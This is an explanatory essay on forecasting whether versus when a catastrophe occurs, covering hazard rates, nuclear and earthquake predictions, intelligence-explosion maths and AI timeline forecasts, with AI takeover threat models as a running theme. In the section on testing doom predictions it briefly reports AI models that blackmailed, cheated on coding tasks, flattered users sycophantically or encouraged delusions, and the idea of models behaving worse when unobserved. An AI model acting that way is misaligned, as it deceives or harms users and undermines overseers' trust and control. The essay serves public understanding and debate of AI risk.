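# Whether and When: Predicting a Catastrophe, Predicting Its Date, and Why AI Timelines Matter for Decisions

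## What is the difference between saying a catastrophe will happen and saying when?

Predicting that a catastrophe will happen is different from predicting when it will happen. In the debate about artificial intelligence, some researchers think that AI much more capable than people would probably kill everyone or take control permanently, and some of them decline to predict the year. How people should respond to such a warning depends partly on whether it includes a date.

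"Superintelligent AI will one day destroy humanity" is an undated prediction, and "Superintelligent AI will destroy humanity before 2040" is a dated one. To defend the undated prediction, a person needs reasons to think that someone will eventually build such AI and that nobody will keep it under control. To defend the dated one, they also need evidence about how quickly AI improves, what could stall it, and how long an AI would take to do the damage. If people are still around on 1 January 2040, the dated prediction is false, but the undated one could still come true. Either is a reason to fund safety research, but only the dated one helps a funder decide whether a twenty-year research programme would finish in time.

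### Occurrence, timing and conditional claims

An occurrence claim is a claim that an event will happen at some unspecified time. A timing claim is a claim about when it will happen, and is most useful as a probability for each period, such as 5 percent before 2030 and 20 percent during the 2030s. A conditional claim is a claim that an event will happen if something else happens first.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a conditional claim. A reader could accept it and still expect no catastrophe, because they believe governments will ban superintelligent AI forever. The title also gives no date, which fits the authors' view that the outcome is easy to predict and the date is hard. It becomes an occurrence claim only if one adds that somebody will build superintelligent AI, and a timing claim only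 if one also adds when.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put these pieces into a formula. "P(doom)" is the popular name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. They build it from four probabilities:

- p₁, that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change civilisation) arrives within a set period;
- p₂, that it takes over decision-making if it arrives;
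- p₃, that its goals conflict with human flourishing if it takes over;
- p₄, that nobody can correct its goals later if they start out well.

Doom then has probability p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. One row of the economists' table of scenarios is named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It sets p₁ at 0.95 and both p₂ and p₃ at 1, which gives a 95 percent risk. The economists chose these inputs as an illustration, and they should not be read as Yudkowsky's estimates. The book's title amounts to setting p₂ and p₃ to 1, but it leaves open p₁, which depends on the length of the period. If the period is so short that p₁ is only 0.1, the same conditional claim gives a 10 percent risk.

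### The hazard rate

Any probability of a future event needs a time period. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer and co-inventor of public-key cryptography who has written about nuclear risk since the 1980s, compares it to an interest rate in *On the Probability of Nuclear War*. A rate of 50 percent is high per year but low per century, he writes, so a borrower can't judge it without knowing the period.

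The hazard rate supplies the period. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose it is constant at h per year. Split t years into n equal stretches. The chance that the event happens in any one stretch is about ht/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is about (1 − ht/n)^n. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches e^(−ht), where e is roughly 2.718. The cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by year t, is whatever is left:

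1 − e^(−ht)

With a hazard of 1 percent a year, this comes to about 10 percent in 10 years, 63 percent in 100 years and 99.995 percent in 1,000. (The figure for a century falls short of 100 percent because the event can strike only in those futures where it has not already struck.)

The average wait is 1/h, here 100 years, but the average is a poor guide to the date. The event has a 50 percent chance of happening within 69 years, a 5 percent chance of happening within 5, and a 5 percent chance of taking more than 300. So a person could know the hazard exactly and still be unable to date the event to within a factor of sixty. Waiting does not narrow the range either. In a review of the mathematics, *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) calls a constant hazard "memory-less", which means that after fifty years without the event, the chance of it in the next ten is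 the same as it was for the first ten.

However small h is, ht grows without limit over time, so the cumulative probability approaches 1. This is true whether the hazard is 1 percent a year or one in a million a year. Saying only that a catastrophe will happen eventually therefore gives little information, because two people can agree on that while one expects to wait a century and the other a million years.

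### Two nuclear warnings

According to the political scientist Joseph Nye in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that it was "a mathematical certainty" that a nuclear war would break out in the next ten years. No nuclear war had broken out by 1970, so his claim about timing was wrong.

The quiet decade was much weaker evidence about the danger itself. If the hazard had been 1 percent a year, the chance of ten years without a war would have been 90 percent. At 10 percent a year, it would still have been 37 percent. A longer record distinguishes better between these hazards. The chance of no war in the 66 years from 1960 to 2026 would be about one in two under a constant 1 percent hazard, but about one in 700 under a constant 10 percent hazard.

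In 1985, Hellman's *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* warned of nuclear war without giving a date. Hellman described the world as moving between two states, armed defence and global war. It had entered global war in 1914 and 1939 and come back both times, but Hellman's working assumption was that nuclear weapons had made a return impossible. If there is some chance each year of entering a state that nobody can leave, the world eventually enters it, just as a person who keeps playing Russian roulette eventually dies. In that game, 16.7 percent of players die on the first pull of the trigger and 97.4 percent die within twenty. Hellman concluded that war was inevitable so long as its probability "stays bigger than zero", even if that probability varied with time.

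That last addition is wrong. In *Survival Strategies*, the mathematician Eubanks (2008) worked out under what conditions something has a chance above zero of surviving forever. It has no such chance if the yearly risk is constant, but it does if the risk shrinks fast enough, even if the risk never reaches zero. Suppose each year's risk is a fixed fraction b of the previous year's. All future years together are then about as dangerous as 1/(1 − b) years at the starting level. Nye quotes an example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, in which the risk starts at 1 percent and falls each year to 80 percent of what it was the year before. Here 1/(1 − 0.8) is 5, so the whole future carries the risk of five years at 1 percent, or about 5 percent.

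The table applies the same arithmetic to four hazards that all begin at 1 percent in the first year.

| How the hazard changes | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 percent | 10% | 63% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Falls by a fifth each year | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Falls in the same way, but towards a floor of 0.1 percent | 5% | 14% | 65% | 100% |
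| 1 percent divided by the number of the year | 3% | 5% | 7% | 100% |

The last row shows why the right-hand column can mislead if too much is read into it. The hazard in that row never stops falling, but so slowly that the event is mathematically certain to happen eventually. Even so, the chance that it has happened does not reach one half for about 10^30 years.

The more practical worry is that the yearly risk may never fall below some fixed level. Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, argues that even scrapping every existing weapon would not change the logic, because people will always know how to build new ones. If that knowledge keeps the yearly risk above a fixed level, however low, catastrophe is again inevitable. Elsewhere Hellman concludes that the only way to survive is to keep reducing the probability, "driving it ever closer to zero", which is consistent with Eubanks's mathematics. *Nuclear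 War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* makes the same point by tying near-certainty to a yearly likelihood that is "nondecreasing".

The argument therefore depends on whether the hazard falls, which is an empirical question. Nye thinks that coin flips and revolvers are the wrong models because each flip is independent of the last, while people react to what has just happened. In Nye's view, the chance of war was lower in 1963 because it had been so high during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Hellman considered the same possibility in the course handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* but gave it less weight. To estimate the yearly risk, Hellman counted three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have set off a major crisis over Cuba, or 6 percent a year. One of the three did, so the rate of such crises was 2 percent a year. The rate might be lower today if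 leaders learned from 1962, but two of the three events came later, which Hellman took as a sign that they had not learned enough. Hellman put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, based on the recollections of people who were in the room. Multiplying this by the crisis rate gives a 0.2 to 1 percent chance each year that a crisis over Cuba leads to nuclear use. That estimate leaves out all other triggers and does not account for the further step to full-scale war.

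The record is thin, with one crisis in fifty years, and the last step depends on judgement. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser thought they were about 1 percent.

### Combining a date with a conditional risk

For AI there is no such record. Growiec and Prettner write that the risk has no historical precedents or even close analogies. Forecasters therefore tend to estimate how likely AI is to reach some level of capability in each period, and how likely a catastrophe is if it gets there in that period. Multiplying the two probabilities for each period and adding the results gives the overall risk.

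A forecaster's rough, exploratory figures from 2022 illustrate this. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in the period | Risk of existential catastrophe if it arrives then | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
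| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **50.45%** |

The risk falls with later arrival, partly because the forecaster expected extra years to help technical safety work, but it does not fall by much. Every conditional risk lies between 45 and 65 percent, so the total must too, whatever anyone believes about dates. Two people who accept these conditional risks can therefore nearly agree about whether a catastrophe will happen and still disagree sharply about when. Suppose a second person accepts them but expects AGI much sooner, with a 60 percent chance for 2025 to 2030, 30 percent for 2030 to 2040 and 5 percent for each of the two later periods. That person's overall risk is 57 percent, close to the forecaster's 50, but their risk from AGI that arrives before 2040 is about 53 percent, compared with the forecaster's 21.

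The total of 50.45 percent is an occurrence claim because it has no date. It assumes that AGI will arrive at some point, since the chances of arrival add up to 100 percent. A forecaster who thought AGI might never arrive would need to add a row with a risk of zero. The table also needs updating as time passes. The first row no longer applies because AGI had not arrived by 2025, but spreading its 1 percent proportionally over the other rows only lowers the total to 50.3 percent.

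### Timeline to what?

The second column of that table is an AI timeline, which is a person's probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability. People often shorten a timeline to one year, as in "my timeline is 2035", usually meaning the year by which they think the chance reaches one half. This leaves out the spread of the distribution. It can also leave out the level of capability, so people who seem to disagree may not. For example, two people might both expect AI that doubles the rate of technological progress by 2035 and AI that outdoes the best people at everything by 2050, but one might report only 2035 and the other only 2050.

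Predicting when AI will reach a certain capability doesn't settle when a catastrophe will happen. Growiec and Prettner measure the time to extinction from the moment AI takes over, which may come some time after transformative AI arrives. In one of their scenarios, the AI's goals leave out something that people need to stay alive, such as fresh water. People survive until the AI discovers a technology that lets it stop providing that good, and then everyone dies. The point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent the catastrophe, comes earlier, when they lose the power to interfere. Anyone who wants to prevent the deaths has to succeed before the takeover, even if the deaths are decades off.

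## Why can someone foresee an outcome and be unable to date it?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the lack of a date weakens their warning. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their book, they divide predictions into "easy calls" and "hard calls". They think people can know now that smarter-than-human AI would be dangerous, but that predicting when it will arrive is a hard call.

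Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions, wrote a letter in 1939 warning the United States about nuclear weapons. The first test came six years later, a date he could not have predicted when he wrote the letter. Physics was enough to show that a bomb might work, but the date also depended on how much the government would spend and how fast engineers could produce the fissile material.

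Yudkowsky and Soares add that not knowing the date is no reason to assume it is far off. In 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who insist on a date before acting will not act at all.

Szilard's letter is a single success chosen in hindsight, and people have also foreseen inventions that never came. His insight was that a device could work, which is closer to "superintelligent AI is possible" than to "superintelligent AI will kill everyone". To tell whether an outcome is an easy call, one has to look at how it would come about.

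### Many routes to one end

A novice who plays chess against a strong program will lose, though nobody can say on which move. There are many ways to lose, and a novice who avoids one soon runs into another.

The same can be true of a technology. Suppose five separate lines of research could each produce superintelligent AI, and each has a constant hazard of 1 percent a year. The chance that at least one succeeds within a century is 99.3 percent, compared with 63 percent for a single line. The date is still very uncertain, because the first success has a 5 percent chance of coming within about a year and a 5 percent chance of taking more than about 60 years. Adding lines of research makes success more certain and brings it closer, but the range of likely dates stays just as wide relative to the expected wait.

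This works only if the routes are independent. A worldwide ban, or an obstacle common to all five, could block them all at once.

Yudkowsky and Soares also apply this kind of reasoning to what happens after someone builds the AI. They think training could leave an AI with many different goals and that most of them would end badly for people, so nobody needs to know which goal it will have to predict the outcome. This argument is much more contentious than the claim that several routes lead to the technology. The chess comparison assumes that there is a contest with two sides, that the AI wants to win, and that people die if it wins. A critic can reject any of these assumptions.

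### Stress that builds until something sets it off

The plates on either side of a fault keep moving, so the fault must eventually slip, but the timing depends on where and when a small patch of rock gives way. *New earthquake study finds San Andreas fault is primed* (Chang, 2026) reported that California's San Andreas and San Jacinto faults are under more stress than at any time in the last 1,000 years. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *'The Big One' is coming, but when?* (2026), scientists agree that a massive San Andreas earthquake will happen, but predicting when is nearly impossible.

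In the 1980s, seismologists thought they had found a stretch of the San Andreas Fault where earthquakes came regularly enough to predict the date of the next one. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck near the small town of Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) gives the average interval as 21.9 years. The earthquakes were also alike. Those of 1934 and 1966 started in the same place and broke the fault in the same direction, and a foreshock of magnitude 5.1 came 17 minutes before each.

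The 1934 earthquake came about a decade too early. To explain this, Bakun and Lindh assumed that stress rises at a constant rate until it reaches a ceiling. A smaller shock could set off the earthquake before then, as they suspected had happened in 1934, but nothing could delay it once stress reached the ceiling. Each earthquake released about 60 centimetres of slip and the plates added 2.8 centimetres a year, so the stress would take about 21 years to build up again. They fitted a line to the dates without 1934 and got January 1988 for the next earthquake, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.2 years on either side, so they expected it before 1993.

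The forecast was the first that the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council had approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*. Researchers filled the area with instruments, hoping to record the fault's last movements before it broke. Several times a week, a laser measured distances of several kilometres to within about a millimetre. Strainmeters in boreholes could detect changes of one part in a billion.

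The predicted earthquake struck on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the 1993 deadline. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that it had a magnitude of 6.0 and stayed within the expected stretch of fault, so the forecast was right about size and place. But the instruments recorded no statistically significant warning sign, and this time there was no magnitude 5 foreshock. The fault had also rebuilt the strain it released in 1966 long before 2004, so it should have ruptured much earlier if there were a fixed ceiling on stress. A nearby earthquake in 1983 may have relieved some of the stress, but that accounts for a delay of a few years at most.

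The 95 percent figure was also less reliable than it looked. Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, objected that Bakun and Lindh had left out the 1934 earthquake, the one that did not fit. With it included, the intervals are roughly 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a standard deviation of about 7 years. If the next interval came from the same bell curve as these five, the 95 percent range would stretch from just after the 1966 earthquake to about 2010. That range includes 2004, but it is too wide to be much use for planning.

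Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, doubt that the regularity was real. They argue that an earthquake like the one in 2004 was reasonably likely to occur by chance. If the hazard were constant, with an average of one earthquake every 22 years, there would be an 18 percent chance of waiting 38 years or more, which supports their argument. They also warn that later versions of the theory are harder to prove wrong because they have more adjustable parameters.

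Seismologists now separate predictions from forecasts. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) says a prediction must give an earthquake's date and time, location and magnitude (*What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*). A forecast gives the probability of an earthquake within a period. USGS states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake and that it does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future.

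Knowing that a very active fault will eventually have a large earthquake is useful even without a date, because a stronger building helps whenever the earthquake comes, and USGS concentrates on making structures safer. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?* is too harsh when it calls such a statement true but "useless" on the grounds that almost nobody can act on it. Engineers do need to know how often a fault breaks, because one that breaks every 200 years justifies more expense than one that breaks every 20,000. Seismologists can estimate that rate from past earthquakes or from how fast the fault slips, without being able to date the next earthquake.

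### A few large discoveries

A technology's arrival can be hard to date because it depends on a few discoveries that nobody has made yet. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematics for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and speeds up its own progress until years of advances take months.

The usual equation for this feedback gives a smooth curve that reaches infinity on a specific date. (In 1960, three researchers fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.) Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with separate discoveries that arrive at random. If A is AI's current capability, the hazard of the next discovery is proportional to A^ε, and each discovery multiplies A by 1 + h.

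When ε is above zero, each discovery makes the next one come sooner on average. The waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, so the explosion is certain. When ε is zero or below, the explosion never happens. In this model, luck affects when the explosion comes but not whether it does. Reaching infinity marks where the model breaks down and is not meant literally.

For their numerical illustration, Li and colleagues set ε at 0.39. Suppose each discovery doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average. Each later wait is then, on average, 2^(−0.39) or about 0.763 times as long as the one before. Adding them all up gives an expected total of

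4.5 / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months

The first three waits make up more than half of that total, and any of them could be much shorter or longer than its average. As a result, there is a 5 percent chance the explosion comes within 9.7 months and a 5 percent chance it takes more than 31.9 months.

As the explosion gets closer, the uncertainty about its date shrinks in months but stays just as large relative to the time remaining, even for someone who knows ε and h exactly. Suppose four doublings have happened. The next wait now averages about 1.5 months instead of 4.5, and every wait after it has shrunk by the same factor. The remaining time therefore has the same distribution as at the start, scaled down, with a mean of 6.4 months and a 90 percent range of 3.3 to 10.8. Its standard deviation is still 37 percent of the mean. Past discoveries can't reduce this percentage, because all the uncertainty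 is in the timing of discoveries still to come.

How wide the range is depends on the size of the discoveries.

| Each discovery multiplies capability by | Expected time to explosion | 90 percent range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | less than one in a trillion |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
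| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

With many small discoveries, the lucky and unlucky waits mostly cancel out. With a few large ones, they don't.

Dating the explosion is even harder because nobody knows ε. Li and colleagues chose a distribution for ε that matches the uncertainty in a published estimate of the returns to AI research. Under that distribution, there is a 74 percent chance that ε is above zero, which means an explosion happens. If it does, the smooth version of the model gives a median wait of 17 months, with a 15 percent chance of more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of ε barely above zero produce very long delays.

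These numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast. The model holds ε constant and leaves out limits on computing power and data. In versions where each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy, capability never reaches infinity, though it can still grow extremely fast. The table also shows how much the results depend on the size of a typical AI discovery, which nobody has measured.

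### When the near future is easier to predict

The near future is often easier to predict than the distant future. A weather forecast for tomorrow is more reliable than one for ten days ahead, because small errors in today's measurements grow over time. Seismologists can likewise give useful odds of aftershocks in the days after a large earthquake, because aftershocks usually become rarer and smaller in a regular way.

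Compounding has the same effect on long-range forecasts of growth. If something grows by 5 to 10 percent a year, it will be 1.05 to 1.10 times its present size after one year and 11 to 117 times its present size after fifty.

A distant outcome is easier to predict only when different paths lead to the same result. A chemist can often predict how a reaction will end without being able to follow its stages, because the chemicals settle into a stable state. Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI has a similar end state, since almost any goals that training might produce would lead a superintelligent AI to kill people. If the result depends instead on how companies train, test and correct their systems over many years, predicting it is hard, like forecasting the weather ten days ahead, and leaving out the date does not make it easier.

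### Can anyone test an undated prediction of doom?

If a prediction has no date, there is never a year in which the person who made it has to admit being wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a broader complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its main objection is that the theory behind the book is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes no testable predictions about the AI systems that come before superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, and note that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

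Barnett and colleagues want evidence from existing AI systems, though they say it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence first. They think the evidence so far points against hostility. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's goals, because companies trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. It could be true, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

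One reply is that the claim applies only if AI is superintelligent, so the good behaviour of weaker AI does not contradict it. S.K., who answered the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong, notes that no known model could take over or survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. The lack of attempts is therefore weak evidence of safety, but S.K.'s argument provides no evidence of danger.

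Another reply is that people can test parts of the argument now. Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives an AI drives that only partly match what its developers wanted, which should show up as odd behaviour in current systems. They list six examples, including a Claude model that blackmailed, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot extremely sycophantic. Barnett and colleagues answer that people blackmail, cheat and flatter too, so the list fits a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. S.K. counters with GPT-4o's fixation on spirals, which is harder to explain as a human failing.

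S.K. also cites a 2025 investigation of chatbots that encourage delusions. Kimi K2, whose training did not reward flattering users, encouraged delusions least often. S.K. takes this as a sign that models learn whatever earns them reward. But the result fits equally well with Barnett and colleagues' argument that developers largely get what they train for, since a model that nobody trained to flatter should flatter less. To decide between the two theories, researchers need cases where the theories make different predictions.

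A forecaster can predict what will happen before a catastrophe without knowing its date. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can say where telescopes will find it next month, and a climate scientist who projects conditions in 2100 can also project them for 2040. Likewise, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, new situations should keep revealing behaviour that developers don't want as AI becomes more capable. Fixes should mostly hide the problem or move it elsewhere, and models that can tell when they are being watched should behave worse when they think they aren't. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep finding and fixing faults, as they say happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If Barnett and colleagues are right, serious failures should become rarer, even in tests that a model doesn't recognise as tests.

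The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of doom, because near-certainty requires a theory that has made better predictions than its rivals. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss the risk, because a theory that nobody has properly tested may still be true, and a 10 percent chance of that would matter a great deal.

Waiting for decisive evidence could also be dangerous. Li and colleagues calculated how long an observer would need to tell an intelligence explosion from steady growth, with a 5 percent chance of error either way. If each discovery doubles capability, the observer has to see nine discoveries, even with a perfect record of when each arrived. By then, only 1.7 months remain on average.

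### What should people conclude from quiet years?

LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* compares waiting for an earthquake at Parkfield to waiting for a bus due at noon. After noon, a man who is sure the bus is on its way should think each passing minute brings it closer, while a man who thinks it might have been cancelled should grow more confident that it was.

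Under Bakun and Lindh's model, the chance of no earthquake at Parkfield between 1985 and 1993 was only 5 percent. Under a constant hazard, with an average of one earthquake every 22 years, it was about 70 percent. The quiet years therefore favoured the constant hazard by fourteen to one. But they gave no reason to doubt that another earthquake would come, since both models implied that one eventually would.

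An AI catastrophe might never happen, so years without one can also be evidence against the claim that one will happen. Suppose a person thinks three possibilities are equally likely: a 10 percent chance of catastrophe each year, a 1 percent chance each year, and no chance at all. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. To apply Bayes' rule, the person multiplies each starting probability by the chance of ten years without a catastrophe under that possibility, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

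| Possibility | Belief at the start | Chance of ten quiet years | Belief after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent a year | 33% | 37% | 16% |
| 1 percent a year | 33% | 90% | 40% |
| No danger | 33% | 100% | 44% |

The probability that the catastrophe ever happens falls from 67 to 56 percent, while the probability that it happens within the next ten years falls proportionally more, from 24 to 14 percent. Years without a catastrophe mostly count against the view that the danger is high now, because they would be likely if the danger were small or distant.

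This calculation assumes that the catastrophe could have happened during those ten years. If it requires superintelligent AI and nobody had built any, the years were bound to be quiet however deadly such AI would be. They are then evidence only about how quickly people can build it. Someone who was 90 percent confident in 2016 that superintelligent AI would kill everyone has no reason to lower that figure just because everyone is still alive. Evidence for raising or lowering it comes from how AI systems have behaved as they became more capable. The hazard can even rise during quiet years as AI improves, much as strain builds on a fault that has not yet slipped.

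## How accurate are near and distant forecasts, and where do AI forecasts stand?

Forecasts get less accurate as they reach further ahead, but how quickly depends on the subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about world politics in the 1980s and later checked which came true. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* compares the experts' forecasts for the next year or two with longer ones, mostly three to five years ahead.

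The experts' accuracy declined less steeply than Tetlock later made it sound when he wrote that it "declined toward chance five years out". Luke Muehlhauser reexamined the scores in Open Philanthropy's 2019 report *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. In the short term, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points, and their forecasts accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes. In the longer term, the figures were 16 points and 13 percent. Forecasts by people outside their own field accounted for 14 percent of the variation in the short term and 13 percent in the longer term, so the experts' small lead had disappeared.

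In Tetlock's later tournaments, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the likelier outcome a year before a question closed. The best forecasters, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did better. According to Open Philanthropy, they were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. But most questions closed within six months, so the tournaments provide little evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

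### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts over much longer periods in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability that each of about twenty countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

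The table gives their Brier scores. A Brier score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The "base rate" column shows the score for giving every case the same probability, the share of cases in which the event happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this score is hard to beat.

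| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secession | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The experts' forecasts about nuclear weapons had half the error of the base rate, even over 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that tested a weapon within that time and 9 percent to the others. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away", and it tested its first bomb in 2006. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, which barely beat the base rate at 25 years.

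These results probably make long-range forecasting look more accurate than it is. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and they describe the period as placid. Only 15 of the forecasters were experts on nuclear proliferation. They spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 percent of all answers were zero.

The forecasters also underestimated how risk accumulates. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance in the next five years, and expects the hazard to stay constant, should give 41 percent for the next 25 years. Most people who started at 10 percent or more gave lower probabilities for the later periods than a constant hazard would imply.

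Forecasts of rare catastrophes are also hard to judge, because whoever gives the lowest probability has the best record until the disaster happens. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent, and the non-experts put it at 13 percent. No war came, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out in those ten years, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 on the combined 10- and 25-year questions. We observe only one outcome, so we can't tell from the scores whose probability was right.

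### Why the long-range record is so thin

Muehlhauser looked for other large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that very little could be learned from them. Many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Even precise forecasts rarely came with a probability, so a person who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or very overconfident. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, so it is hard to tell whether the forecasters showed skill or picked easy questions. In most cases nobody had planned to check the answers, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

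Open Philanthropy funded a new study of old forecasts, but the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would happen, which caused problems. In 1975, for example, someone correctly predicted what equipment three deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study marked this forecast wrong by 13 years because the stations already had that equipment in 1972. It also scored a forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, even though that forecast gave no date for fusion's arrival.

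There is modest evidence that experts can predict some slow political changes decades ahead, but almost no evidence on whether anyone can predict that far ahead when a new technology will arrive. We therefore have to judge AI forecasts mainly by their own record.

### AI has mostly arrived early

C. P. Snow predicted nuclear war within ten years, and it didn't happen. AI forecasters have more often expected events later than they came. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's predicted date for AGI moved from 2049 to 2033 over two years in the early 2020s.

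Another weakness of surveys of AI researchers is that the answers depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and produced one to suit the question.

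In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored several groups of forecasters against the previous 18 months of progress. Some of the forecasts are Todd's own, because Todd argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility and later joined a forecasting panel.

| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
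| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
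| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd thinks that what they promised within six months took between six and 18 months. The largest miss was in mathematics, where the researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

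This is a poor record, but the errors are not independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so many forecasters predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributed to models trained to reason before answering. Anyone who underestimated that one change would have predicted progress that was too slow on nearly every row of the table, so the six misses are not six separate proofs that AI always beats expectations.

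Forecasters have predicted AI's effect on the economy better than its performance on tests, which has improved much faster than they expected. Most expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been little. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may even prove too high.

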